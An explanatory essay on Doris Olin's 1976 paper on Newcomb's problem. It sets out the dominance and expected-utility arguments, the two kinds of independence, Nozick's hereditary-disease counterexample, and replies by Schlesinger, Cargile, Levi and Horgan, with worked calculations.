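# Doris Olin's "Newcomb's Problem: Further Investigations" (1976)

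## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do two rules of choice disagree about it?

Doris Olin's "Newcomb's Problem: Further Investigations" is a five-page paper in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose without knowing how things will turn out. It appeared in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* in 1976 and is an early reply to a puzzle that the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the puzzle, two rules that most people would readily accept lead to opposite choices, and philosophers have never agreed on which rule to follow.

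William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, invented the problem. A mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, told it to Nozick in 1963. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), this happened at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and then in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

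### The set-up

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). A predictor, a being that forecasts people's choices, determines what the second box holds. It put the million in if it predicted that she would take only the second box, and left that box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

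The order of events matters. The predictor makes its forecast, then fills the second box or leaves it empty, and she chooses only after that. She knows all of this, and the predictor knows that she knows.

Nozick asked the reader to imagine having enormous confidence in the predictor because of its record, but he gave no percentage for its accuracy. It has often predicted the chooser's own decisions, never wrongly as far as she knows, and it has often been right about other people in the same situation. Nozick left open how it does this. In the restatement he wrote for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974, he suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of human psychology.

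If the predictor foresees that the chooser will decide by chance, for example by tossing a coin, it leaves the second box empty. The chooser then gets either nothing or $1,000.

That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the second box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two arguments

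The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If the chooser takes both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and left the second box empty, so she will almost certainly get $1,000. If she takes only the second box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that and put $1,000,000 in it. She would rather have the million, so she should take only the second box.

Nozick strengthened this with further details, which the philosopher William Lane Craig sets out in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987). Suppose everyone who took only the second box in the past got the million, and all the "shrewdies" who took both went home with $1,000. An onlooker could then sensibly bet, at high odds, that a two-boxer is about to get only $1,000. If the payout were delayed, the two-boxer herself ought to offer that bet.

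The case for two-boxing is that, by the time the chooser acts, the million is either in the second box or it isn't. If it is, both boxes together are worth $1,001,000 and the second box alone is worth $1,000,000. If it isn't, both boxes are worth $1,000 and the second box alone is worth nothing. She gets $1,000 more by taking both in either case, so she doesn't need to know whether the million is there. To illustrate this, Nozick imagined that she can see the $1,000 through the side of the first box, and that a friend who can see into the second is hoping she will take both.

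This second argument applies the dominance principle, which is the rule that one should choose an act over another if it does better in every possible state of the world. The states here are the two columns of the table, and the bottom row beats the top row in both.

The two-boxer expects to end up with $1,000. She still thinks that taking both boxes is the better choice, because on her view the million was never there for her to get. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle thought she was trying to outwit the predictor, and pointed out that the predictor would have foreseen the dominance argument. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that this was too simple. Some of the two-boxers who wrote in regretted that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but did not change their minds.

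### How good does the predictor have to be?

The argument for one-boxing can be put in numbers. The rule behind it is to choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility, meaning the average value of the act's outcomes, each weighted by the probability of its state given that the act is done. For an act A and states S₁, S₂ and so on, that is

P(S₁ given A) × value of A in S₁ + P(S₂ given A) × value of A in S₂ + …

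Later writers often set the predictor's reliability at 90%. Take this to mean that, whichever choice the chooser makes, there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw it. If each dollar is worth as much to her as any other, the sums are

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000. A predictor that is wrong one time in ten is a long way from Nozick's near-perfect being, and the conflict is as sharp as before. In fact it survives with a far worse predictor. Write *r* for the reliability. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *r*. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × (1 − *r*) + $1,000 × *r*, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *r*. The two are equal when

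2,000,000 × *r* = 1,001,000, so *r* = 0.5005.

One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 51% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $510,000 on average and two-boxing $491,000. The threshold is this low because the prizes are so unequal. It equals one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. A moderately good judge of character could therefore serve as the predictor, so the puzzle doesn't depend on omniscience.

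Many of Gardner's readers did this calculation and saw no problem left to discuss. Nozick noted that the figure of 0.5005 depends on treating the value of money as proportional to its amount. He was right, but if value grew only with the square root of the sum, so that a million dollars were worth about 32 times as much as a thousand, the threshold would rise only to about 0.508. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers value money differently. Nozick replied that two people who make the same choices among ordinary gambles, and so value money alike, can still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

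The two-boxer can also calculate expected values. She uses the same probability, *q*, that the million is in the second box whichever act she is considering, because nothing she does now can put the money in or take it out. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*. Both sides can therefore claim to maximize expected value. They disagree about whether the probability of the million should change with the act under consideration.

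### Two kinds of independence

Everyone accepts that the dominance principle has some limit. A student who would rather not study might reason that she will either pass or fail, that in either case she will be happier if she hasn't studied, and that she therefore shouldn't study. Her reasoning is bad because studying makes passing more likely. The principle applies only when the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" can mean two things here.

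States are *probabilistically independent* of the acts if each state has the same probability whichever act is done, and *causally independent* of them if no available act influences which state obtains.

Probabilistic and causal independence usually go together, but smoking shows how one can hold without the other. Smokers get lung cancer more often than other people do, so the probability of cancer is higher given that someone smokes. Smoking also causes cancer, so both kinds of independence fail, and nobody should argue for smoking on the grounds that it is pleasant whether or not one gets cancer. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) compare this with a hypothesis named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, on which a defective gene produces both the taste for smoking and the disease, while smoking itself does no harm. The hypothesis is false, but if it were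 true, the statistics could be the same. Probabilistic independence would still fail, because smoking would still be a sign of cancer to come, but causal independence would hold, because giving up cigarettes would not change the gene.

Newcomb's problem has the structure of Fisher's imaginary case. The million is probably in the second box given that the chooser takes only that box, and probably not there given that she takes both. But her choice has no influence on the prediction, which the predictor has already made. People who think dominance requires probabilistic independence will therefore say that the dominance argument fails, while those who think causal independence is enough will say that it succeeds.

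Decision theorists had only recently acquired the tools to state this. Schmidtz and Wright explain that in Leonard Savage's framework, the standard one in the 1950s, each column of the table has a single probability that applies to every row. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) allowed the probability of a state to differ from act to act, which handles cases like the lazy student's well. Applied to the boxes, Jeffrey's method gives the figures of $900,000 and $101,000. Four years later, Nozick noticed that this method might also go wrong, by counting a connection that is only a sign as if it were an influence.

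William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, came close to this diagnosis in his letter to *Scientific American*. He wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what a single person would get from each choice. Nozick thought the remark unusual because the two-boxers who wrote in had hardly tried to explain where the other side went wrong. But he added that it did not settle the hard question of which probabilities a single person should use.

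### Redrawing the table

There is another way to divide up the possibilities. The columns can record whether the predictor is right, leaving out which choice it foresaw:

| | Predicts correctly | Predicts incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the second box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four outcomes are the same as before, but the two in the bottom row have changed places. One-boxing now pays more if the predictor is right, and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong. Neither row is better in both columns, so the dominance principle does not apply. The expected values at 90% are unchanged.

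John Ferejohn used this table to argue that the puzzle has a solution. The political scientist Steven Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, presented the idea as a way to reconcile dominance with expected utility. Because the table has no dominant act, the chooser is free to maximize expected utility, and she takes only the second box. Craig reports that Brams attached a condition to this solution. The predictor, though usually right, must have no control over whether its predictions are correct. If it had such control, it would be a second player in a game, and the original table would be appropriate. Brams found nothing in Nozick's story to suggest this control, so he preferred Ferejohn's table, and Craig agrees with him.

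But a two-boxer can ask why she should give up the original table, in which taking both boxes dominates. Suppose the million is in the second box. The predictor has then foreseen one-boxing, and the chooser makes the prediction right by taking one box or wrong by taking two. Her act therefore influences whether the prediction is correct. Brams's condition is about the predictor's control and does not address this influence. If the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser, Ferejohn's columns are probabilistically independent of the acts, but not causally independent of them. The original columns are causally independent of the acts, but not probabilistically independent.

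Usually, the states cannot be probabilistically independent of the choice in both tables. If the predictor is right with probability *r* whatever the chooser does, then the probability of the million is *r* given one-boxing and 1 − *r* given two-boxing. These are equal only when *r* is one half, which means the predictor is guessing. Both rules then favour taking both boxes, so they no longer conflict.

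So Ferejohn's table makes the two principles consistent only for someone who already thinks that probabilistic independence is the relevant kind. Schmidtz and Wright raise a similar objection to the corresponding table for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to testify against the other. They argue that if a dominant act exists, a table that doesn't show it is a mistake.

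### Nozick's own answer

Nozick knew both tables and had considered the rule that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. He rejected it, chiefly because of a case about a hereditary disease in which following the rule looks absurd. He concluded that what matters is whether the acts influence which state obtains. In Newcomb's problem they don't, so he favored taking both boxes.

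He held this view without much confidence. He opened the 1969 essay by saying that he was not satisfied with his attempts to work through the problem and hoped that publishing it would prompt a solution. In 1974 he still wrote that Newcomb's case, "although less clear, is still subject to dominance principles", but he warned against settling a hard case just by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. He also allowed an exception, which Craig quotes: if the predictor works by seeing into the future, there is no problem, and one takes only the second box.

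### Gardner's columns

Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. The puzzle reached a much larger audience in July 1973, when Martin Gardner devoted his "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* to it. According to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, Gardner reported there that Newcomb himself would take only the second box. Readers sent more than 650 pages of letters, which Gardner passed to Nozick. Nozick's response filled most of the March 1974 column.

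Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. Isaac Asimov would take both boxes as a gesture in support of free will, even if it lost him a million dollars. Several readers said their choice depended on when the predictor made its forecast. If it did so after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect this; if earlier, they would take both.

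People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are not a random sample, and a majority of 89 to 37 doesn't show which argument is flawed. Nozick concluded that the letters had not settled the problem, and complained that they had started him thinking about it again.

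## What does Olin argue about dominance and expected utility?

Craig cites the second and third pages of Olin's paper, along with papers by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit (1972) and by James Cargile (1975), for the view that the dominance principle is valid only if the states are both causally and probabilistically independent of the acts. On this view, the two-boxer can't appeal to dominance just because her choice doesn't causally influence what is in the second box.

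Craig's citation does not establish whether Olin would take one box or two, how reliable she thought the predictor had to be, or whether she answered Nozick's earlier published counterexample to the restriction. Craig goes on to conclude that the dominance argument fails, but this does not show that Olin was a one-boxer. The conclusion is his own inference, and she may have stated the restriction without accepting it, as Nozick did.

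Under the second half of the rule that Nozick considered and rejected, the chooser should maximize conditional expected utility when the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts. Someone who accepted only the restriction on dominance would lose the dominance argument for taking both boxes, but would not yet have a reason to take only one. That reason comes from the second half of the rule, and Craig does not cite Olin for that half.

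Nozick had already suggested the restriction in his 1963 dissertation, with some reservations because of Newcomb's problem, and Jeffrey had suggested it in *The Logic of Decision*. Many of Gardner's readers had also made the same point in their letters. Olin returned to the two principles in *Newcomb's Problem, Dominance and Expected Utility* (1978).

### Why dominance needs independent states

Dominance lets the chooser ignore how likely each state is. Independence is what entitles her to do so.

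Suppose there are two states, S₁ and S₂. Act A is worth a₁ in S₁ and a₂ in S₂, and act B is worth b₁ and b₂. The conditional expected utility of A minus that of B is the sum of two quantities, W and D:

W = P(S₁ given B) × (a₁ − b₁) + P(S₂ given B) × (a₂ − b₂)

D = [P(S₁ given A) − P(S₁ given B)] × a₁ + [P(S₂ given A) − P(S₂ given B)] × a₂

W measures the difference between the acts within each state, using the same probabilities for both acts. If A dominates B, then a₁ > b₁ and a₂ > b₂, so W is positive whatever the probabilities. D is what A gains or loses because the states have different probabilities given A than given B. When the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, both differences in D are zero and only W is left. The dominant act then has the higher expected utility, so the two principles must agree. When the states are not independent, D can be negative and outweigh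 W.

That is what happens with the boxes. Write P(full | one box) for the probability that the million is in the second box given that the chooser takes only that box, and P(full | both) for its probability given that she takes both. If value is proportional to money, then

- one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × P(full | one box)
- two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × P(full | both) + $1,000

One-boxing therefore has the higher conditional expected utility exactly when

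P(full | one box) − P(full | both) > 0.001.

The one-boxer only needs the difference between the two probabilities to exceed 0.001. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time about both kinds of chooser, the difference is 0.8, which is 800 times as large as it needs to be. The earlier threshold of 50.05% is a special case of this inequality. If the predictor is right with probability *r* whatever the chooser does, the difference is *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when *r* exceeds 0.5005.

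The inequality also covers predictors who are better with one kind of chooser than with the other. A predictor might foresee one-boxing for 99% of the people who take one box and for 98% of the people who take both. This predictor is wrong about nearly every two-boxer, but the difference between the two rates is 0.01, so one-boxing still has the higher expected value, $990,000 against $981,000. A predictor who puts the million in for everybody is never wrong about a one-boxer, but the difference is zero, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 on either principle.

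If the difference is above zero but below 0.001, the states are not independent of the acts, so the restriction forbids the use of dominance. Expected utility still favors taking both boxes. At a difference of 0.0005, for example, the expected value of taking both boxes is $500 higher. Strict independence is therefore not necessary for the two principles to agree. Requiring it does no practical harm to someone who follows Nozick's full rule, because she will calculate the expected utilities and take both boxes anyway.

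A two-boxer can accept this arithmetic. It proves that dominance agrees with *conditional* expected utility whenever the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, but not that conditional expected utility is the right standard when they aren't. The two-boxer assigns the same probability to the million whichever act she considers, so in her calculations D is always zero and dominance never conflicts with expected value. Supporters of the restriction need a separate argument for letting the probabilities vary with the act.

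Nozick supplied one, a peculiar bet, to which dollar amounts are added here for illustration. Act A pays $100 if the chooser does B and $1 if she does A. Act B pays $50 if she does A and $1 if she does B. She will get $1 whichever act she does, so she ought to be indifferent between them. Suppose she decides by tossing a fair coin, so that each act has a probability of one half. Someone who used these probabilities to evaluate both acts would value A at $50.50 and B at $25.50, and would think A much better. Probabilities conditional on each act give the correct value of $1 for both.

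The bet is a good reason not to treat the probabilities of states as fixed in every case. But it doesn't help us choose between the two kinds of independence, because the states here are the chooser's own acts, and someone who favors causal independence will also refuse to treat those acts as beyond the chooser's control.

The probabilistic version of the restriction has the advantage of being easier to state. A chooser can estimate from the predictor's record whether the million is more probable given one act than given the other, without any theory of causes. Jeffrey considered it a virtue of his decision theory that it did not use causal notions. Craig notes that Nozick, who relied on them, admitted using words like "influence" and "affect" without much attention to precision.

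### Bar-Hillel and Margalit on free choice

Bar-Hillel and Margalit made the independence objection in "Newcomb's Paradox Revisited", four years before Olin's paper. *The philosopher's paradox*, a later article on how to choose coherently in Newcomb's problem, lists them among the defenders of one-boxing. It does not list Olin, but it names only a selection of defenders, so her absence is no evidence that she favored taking both boxes.

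According to Craig, Bar-Hillel and Margalit also held that a being with such a record would be evidence against the chooser's belief that she can choose arbitrarily between the boxes. On their view, she would have no free choice but would still have the illusion of one, and she would have to behave as if it were real.

If this is right, it may explain what is wrong with the two-boxer's comparison. The two-boxer points out that $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, but she can get the larger sum only if the predictor has made a mistake. Someone who thinks such a mistake is not a real possibility will rule out that outcome, along with the one in which a one-boxer gets nothing. That leaves a choice between a million dollars and a thousand.

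The argument works only if the predictor is practically perfect, which the independence objection does not require. A predictor who is right 51% of the time is often wrong, and nobody would take its record as a threat to free will. Yet the difference between the two probabilities is still 0.02, twenty times the threshold. There is also some tension in telling the chooser to behave as if she were free. If she must treat both acts as open to her, a two-boxer can say that she must also treat the extra $1,000 as available to her.

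Craig, who takes one box himself, denies that being predicted, even by God, implies a loss of freedom. If God foresees that someone will take one box, it follows that she will not take both, but not that she could not. So a one-boxer has good reason to keep the independence objection and set aside the claim about free will.

### The hereditary disease

Nozick's counterexample to the restriction concerns a man who knows that his father was either S or T but doesn't know which. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the middle thirties. He carried only the dominant gene for it, so all his children will inherit the gene and die of the disease. T did not have the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency to behave like a scholar. Neither T nor the man's mother had this tendency.

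The man is deciding whether to go to graduate school or become a professional baseball player. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he is going to die young. Craig gives the outcomes these values:

| | S is his father | T is his father |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduate school** | −20 | 100 |
| **Baseball** | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is better by 5 in both columns, so it dominates. But choosing it would be a sign that he has the tendency, and therefore the gene. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that S is his father is 0.9 given that he chooses graduate school and 0.1 given that he chooses baseball. The conditional expected utilities are

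- graduate school: 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8
- baseball: 0.1 × (−25) + 0.9 × 95 = 83

Baseball's conditional expected utility is 91 points higher, and it would still be higher with less extreme probabilities. The disease lowers his utility by 120 points in either career, and an academic life is worth 5 points more than an athletic one. Baseball therefore has the higher conditional expected utility whenever the probability of disease given graduate school exceeds its probability given baseball by more than 5/120, or about 4 percentage points. The same calculation gives the threshold for the boxes, where the sums are $1,000 and $1,000,000.

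Nozick wrote in Gardner's column that everyone would surely agree it is "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason. The man's father is either S or T and has been since before the man was born. Becoming a ballplayer would make the man, and anyone watching him, more confident that he is healthy, but he would give up the career he prefers without getting any protection from the disease.

The restriction forbids him to use dominance here. Nozick thought that he obviously may, which is why he made influence the test.

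Nozick considered whether dominance applies in this case because the facts about the father lie in the past, and decided that timing was not the crucial point. As Craig explains, Nozick imagined a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its forecast, the chooser chooses, and someone then puts the money in the boxes according to the forecast. The contents of the second box are not settled when she chooses, but her choice still has no influence on them. Nozick thought this lack of influence mattered more than whether the contents were already fixed.

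The other side had parallel cases too. Robert Heppe, a reader from Fairfax, Virginia, wrote to Gardner that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a game in which the human moves first and openly. A. S. Gilbert of the National Research Council of Canada compared it to a game in which the chooser acts first and an observer tries to convey the choice to a mind reader in the next room, who then guesses what it was. Taking one box is plainly right in Heppe's game, and also in Gilbert's if the mind reader is good enough. But in both games the chooser's act influences the other player's response, so causal and probabilistic independence fail together, and the games can't show that a failure of probabilistic independence is enough by itself. The disease case is a better test because only probabilistic independence fails there.

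### Is the disease case a fair test?

Nozick himself found a weakness in it, which he admitted in a note to the 1969 essay. The man already knows that he would prefer to be an academic. If the gene produces scholarly inclinations, this preference should be as strong a sign of the gene as the decision to go to graduate school. He has the bad news before he decides, and he can't undo it by choosing baseball to get better news.

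In that case the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are wrong for someone in his position. Suppose that, given his preference, the probability that S is his father is 0.9 whichever career he chooses. Graduate school is then worth −8 as before, but baseball is worth 0.9 × (−25) + 0.1 × 95 = −13. Given what he knows, the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, so the restriction allows him to use dominance. Both dominance and conditional expected utility then favor graduate school. A defender of the restriction can therefore get the sensible answer without appealing to influence.

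Nozick wrote that the example works only if the gene produces a tendency to *decide* in a certain way and the man cannot detect it from his own preferences. The man would also have to be unlikely to have the gene if he decides on baseball, even if he does so only because of the expected utilities. Nozick said it was not clear how to work out these details coherently for the disease.

Nozick had other examples that come closer. In one, two brothers face a prisoner's dilemma, and they either both have or both lack a gene that disposes people to perform the dominant act. One brother's choice is therefore evidence of the other's, although neither can influence the other. The first brother can't tell from his preferences beforehand whether he has the gene, because the evidence for it is his decision. Nozick thought that dominance was appropriate in these examples too, but they are less clear-cut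 than the disease case. Someone who refuses to testify because his brother will then probably refuse too does not seem as foolish as someone who takes up baseball to avoid a hereditary illness.

Newcomb's problem is closer to the brothers than to the disease in this respect. The predictor forecasts the decision itself, including any change of mind, so the chooser can't make the states probabilistically independent of her acts by examining her inclinations first. A supporter of the restriction can point to this as the relevant difference between the boxes and the disease, and it does explain why the probabilities keep varying with the act in one case and may not in the other. But it doesn't explain why a lasting sign should count in favor of an act that doesn't influence what it is a sign of. If there were a gene for a fatal disease that showed itself only in people's final decisions about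 their careers, the supporter of Nozick's two-part rule would have to advise the man to play baseball.

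## How did Schlesinger, Cargile and Levi treat the predictor's reliability?

To work out conditional expected utilities, the chooser needs the probability of the million given each choice, but she has only the predictor's record. Several philosophers asked whether this is enough. George Schlesinger argued in 1974 that a good record gives no reason to trust the next forecast. In 1975 James Cargile and Isaac Levi argued that the chance of a correct forecast can depend on what the chooser picks.

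### Schlesinger on free choices

Schlesinger called his paper "The Unpredictability of Free Choices". *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) reports that he considered free will inherently unpredictable and held that no amount of evidence from past cases could raise the chooser's confidence in the predictor. On this view, a predictor who has been right a thousand times has been very lucky, and the next forecast is no better than a guess, so the two rules would no longer conflict.

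This is hard to accept unless one is already certain that such predictions are impossible. Someone guessing at random between two equally likely choices has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Suppose the chooser initially thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the predictor has a method that never fails, and that otherwise it is guessing. After 20 correct forecasts, she should be about 99.9% confident that it has the method. She could still doubt this after a long record of success only if she had started with a probability of zero, or extremely close to it. So Schlesinger's claim about evidence depends entirely on his reasons for thinking that free choices can't be predicted.

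Others who saw a conflict between prediction and freedom denied that the choice is free. Craig quotes Don Locke, who wrote in 1978 that the predictor's success is a reason to think he has "no choice in the matter at all".

### The well-wisher

Schlesinger also argued directly for taking both boxes. He turned Nozick's onlooker, the friend who can see into the second box, into an adviser and claimed that one-boxers contradict themselves. The argument, as Craig reports it, can be set out like this:

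1. A well-wisher can see inside the second box and wants the chooser to do as well as possible.
2. If he sees the million, he knows that she can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, so he hopes she will take both boxes.
3. If he sees an empty box, he knows that she can have $1,000 or nothing, so he again hopes she will take both.
4. He would therefore advise her to take both whatever he saw, and she can work this out without asking him.
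5. A sufficiently intelligent and well-informed well-wisher always advises her to do what is in her best interests.
6. So taking both boxes is in her best interests. Anyone who denies this is saying that it is not in her best interests to do what is in her best interests.

The argument works only if the onlooker's presence makes no difference to the problem. Nozick discussed this in Scientific American (1974), in reply to a reader named Kalelkar, who had appealed to the double-slit experiment in quantum mechanics to suggest that intuition might mislead us about the boxes. Nozick imagined that someone had been staring into the second box for a week before the choice, and he thought this didn't make the decision significantly different.

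A one-boxer should question step 5. The well-wisher's advice is right given what he knows. Once he has seen the million, its probability for him is 1 whether the chooser takes one box or two, so his expected utility calculation favors taking both. The chooser hasn't seen inside, and for her the probability still depends on how many boxes she takes.

A chooser should sometimes ignore advice from someone who knows everything relevant that she knows and more, though a two-boxer will answer that this is strange, especially when the chooser can tell in advance what the advice will be. Suppose the lazy student has a friend who has learned the result of an exam she hasn't yet taken. A friend who reasoned like Schlesinger's well-wisher would advise her not to study, whatever the result, and she would be foolish to listen, because the result depends on whether she studies. The well-wisher's advice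 is safe only if the chooser has no influence on what he sees. She has no influence on what is in the boxes, but the dominance argument already uses that premise. Someone who thinks causal independence isn't enough for dominance has no reason to think it is enough here.

The argument does show a drawback of one-boxing, though. Suppose the well-wisher offers to tell the chooser what is in the box. Once she knew, she would take both boxes, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time would probably have foreseen this. By her own calculation, listening is therefore worth $101,000, while refusing to listen and taking one box is worth $900,000. She should pay up to $799,000 to avoid receiving free and accurate information.

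Craig thinks a friend who can see inside the second box would want the chooser to take only that box. He thinks hoping would be out of place, though, because one look tells the friend what she is going to do. If he sees the million, he is glad that she will take one box, and if he sees nothing, he regrets that she is about to take both. This assumes a predictor who is practically never wrong. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a friend who sees the million still has something to hope for. Craig's view also has an odd consequence. He says that if the chooser could see the million herself and took both boxes, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or in some way unreal.

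In *Aspects of Time* (1980), Schlesinger made the predictor himself the well-wisher. Having sealed the boxes, the predictor knows that the chooser can't lose anything by taking both. If asked whether she would lose by doing so, he would have to say no, although he might add that taking both "is not open" to her. Craig replies that the predictor would say yes, because he would not have put the million in if she were going to take both. When the predictor imagines her choosing differently, Schlesinger has him hold the contents of the box fixed, while Craig has him hold the accuracy of the forecast fixed.

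### Replies to Schlesinger

Cargile did not think that prediction threatens freedom. Craig quotes his remark that the player is free but "cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice". If Cargile is right, the chooser can trust the predictor's record and still believe that both choices are open to her, so Schlesinger loses his main reason for distrusting the record.

But the word "seen" matters, because when one person watches another choose, the choice influences what the watcher believes. If the predictor saw the future in the same way, the prediction would depend causally on the choice, and even Nozick would take only the second box. Craig lists Cargile, J. L. Mackie and Schlesinger among the philosophers who objected that this kind of prediction would require causes to work backward in time. Cargile's remark is therefore a good answer to the worry about freedom, but it does not settle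 what to do when the predictor relies on ordinary evidence about the chooser.

Benditt and Ross replied to Schlesinger in 1976. Weber lists them, together with Locke and Horgan, as critics whose counterarguments were largely intuitive.

Schlesinger (1977) maintained his position in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*. He argued that a story that leads to a contradiction must be impossible, so he had to reject some part of this one. He rejected the predictor's near-infallibility because, while we can certainly put two boxes in front of a player, nobody observes near-infallibility. We only infer it from past successes.

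This argument has two problems. First, the recommendation to take one box comes from the rule of maximizing conditional expected utility, not from the story, so one could reject the rule and keep the predictor, as Nozick did. Second, denying that the predictor is nearly infallible doesn't remove the conflict between the two rules, which remains even at 51% accuracy. Schlesinger would have to deny that anyone could predict such choices even slightly better than chance, but people who know each other well often seem to do better than that.

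Craig cites Robert Grandy's 1977 paper "What the Well-Wisher Didn't Know" on a different point, that it doesn't matter whether the prediction comes before the choice. This point also raises a difficulty for the well-wisher argument. In Nozick's variant where someone fills the boxes after the choice, the well-wisher would have nothing to look at when the chooser decides, yet the chooser has no more influence on the money than in the usual version. If taking both boxes is right in the usual version because she has no influence, it is right in this one too, and the case for it doesn't need a well-wisher who can see into the box.

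### Levi's missing probabilities

Levi did not need to deny that the predictor is good. His objection in "Newcomb's Many Problems" (1975), which he pressed again in 1982 against the one-boxer Terence Horgan, is that the usual story leaves out some of the probabilities that the calculation requires. Craig explains that Levi accused Horgan of moving from the first of these claims to the second:

- If the predictor foresees two-boxing, the chooser will probably take both boxes.
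- If the chooser takes both boxes, the predictor will probably have foreseen it.

The first is how often the predictor's forecasts come true. It can differ greatly from the second, which is how often the forecast was correct among people who made a certain choice. Conditional expected utility uses the second kind of probability.

Suppose 100,000 people play. The predictor expects 10 of them to take one box and the other 99,990 to take both, and 90% of each group do as predicted.

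| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Took only the second box** | 9 | 9,999 | 10,008 |
| **Took both boxes** | 1 | 89,991 | 89,992 |
| **Total** | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The predictor is right in 90,000 of the 100,000 cases, or 90%. But only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers get the million, so they average about $899. Of the 89,992 two-boxers, one gets $1,001,000 and the others get $1,000, so they average about $1,011. One-boxers get the million more often, but only by about 0.09 percentage points, and the difference would have to exceed 0.1 points for them to average more than two-boxers.

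Now suppose the predictor predicted that 50,000 people would take one box and 50,000 would take both, and again 90% of each group did as predicted. One-boxers would average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, as in the standard calculation. Someone who knows only that 90% of each kind of prediction come true can't tell which of these situations she is in.

Levi concluded that the story does not make either choice rationally preferable, and so he was labeled a "no-boxer". But he agreed that one should take only the second box if the predictor never errs, because then nobody in the table chooses differently from the forecast, and everyone who takes only that box gets the million.

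This is correct as a point about probability, but it is less clear how much it should worry a one-boxer, because the example only works with very lopsided forecasts. If 90% of each kind of forecast come true, two-boxers average more only when the predictor expects one of the two choices from no more than 11 people in 100,000. With a better predictor, the forecasts must be even more lopsided. If 99% come true and the predictor expects only 10 people in 100,000 to take one box, one-boxers average about $9,800 and two-boxers about $1,001. Unless the chooser suspects that the predictor makes nearly the same forecast for everyone, she can know very little about how often it makes each forecast and still calculate that one-boxing has the higher expected value. Levi's objection is stronger against weak predictors. At 51%, two-boxers average more whenever the predictor expects one-boxing from fewer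 than about 1.3% of players.

*A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* (1976), which defends taking both boxes, adds conditions to the story to address Levi's point that "merely a lot of successful prediction is not enough". A later note makes the choice harder by replacing the million with a certificate of eternal happiness and the empty box with eternal damnation. The author, still a two-boxer, wonders whether anyone "would have the courage to be rational". Raising the large prize also weakens Levi's objection in practice. With a billion-dollar prize, one-boxers in the 100,000-player example would average about $899,000 and two-boxers about $12,000.

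### Horgan's reply, and what Nozick wrote

Horgan conceded Levi's point about the usual statement of the puzzle. If one says only that most of the predictor's one-box forecasts and most of its two-box forecasts have been correct, the probabilities needed for the calculation don't follow. But he had always taken the story to include that almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, that almost everyone who took only the second got $1,000,000, and that the chooser knows this. He thought this was the natural reading because the two principles conflict only if it is true. He said that if there was no fact about whether these conditions belonged to Newcomb's problem, he would stipulate that they did.

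The original wording partly supports each of them. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick introduced the predictor with a record that Levi could accept. That record is flawless only for the chooser's own past choices, which need not have involved any boxes. A predictor can often be right about other people while being wrong about nearly all the one-boxers among them, as in the example.

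Craig defends Horgan by pointing out that Nozick went on to say that every past one-boxer got the million and every past two-boxer got $1,000. This gives the predictor's reliability among people who made each choice, which Levi said was missing. Craig concludes that the original problem is not underdetermined and that Levi was discussing a weakened version of it.

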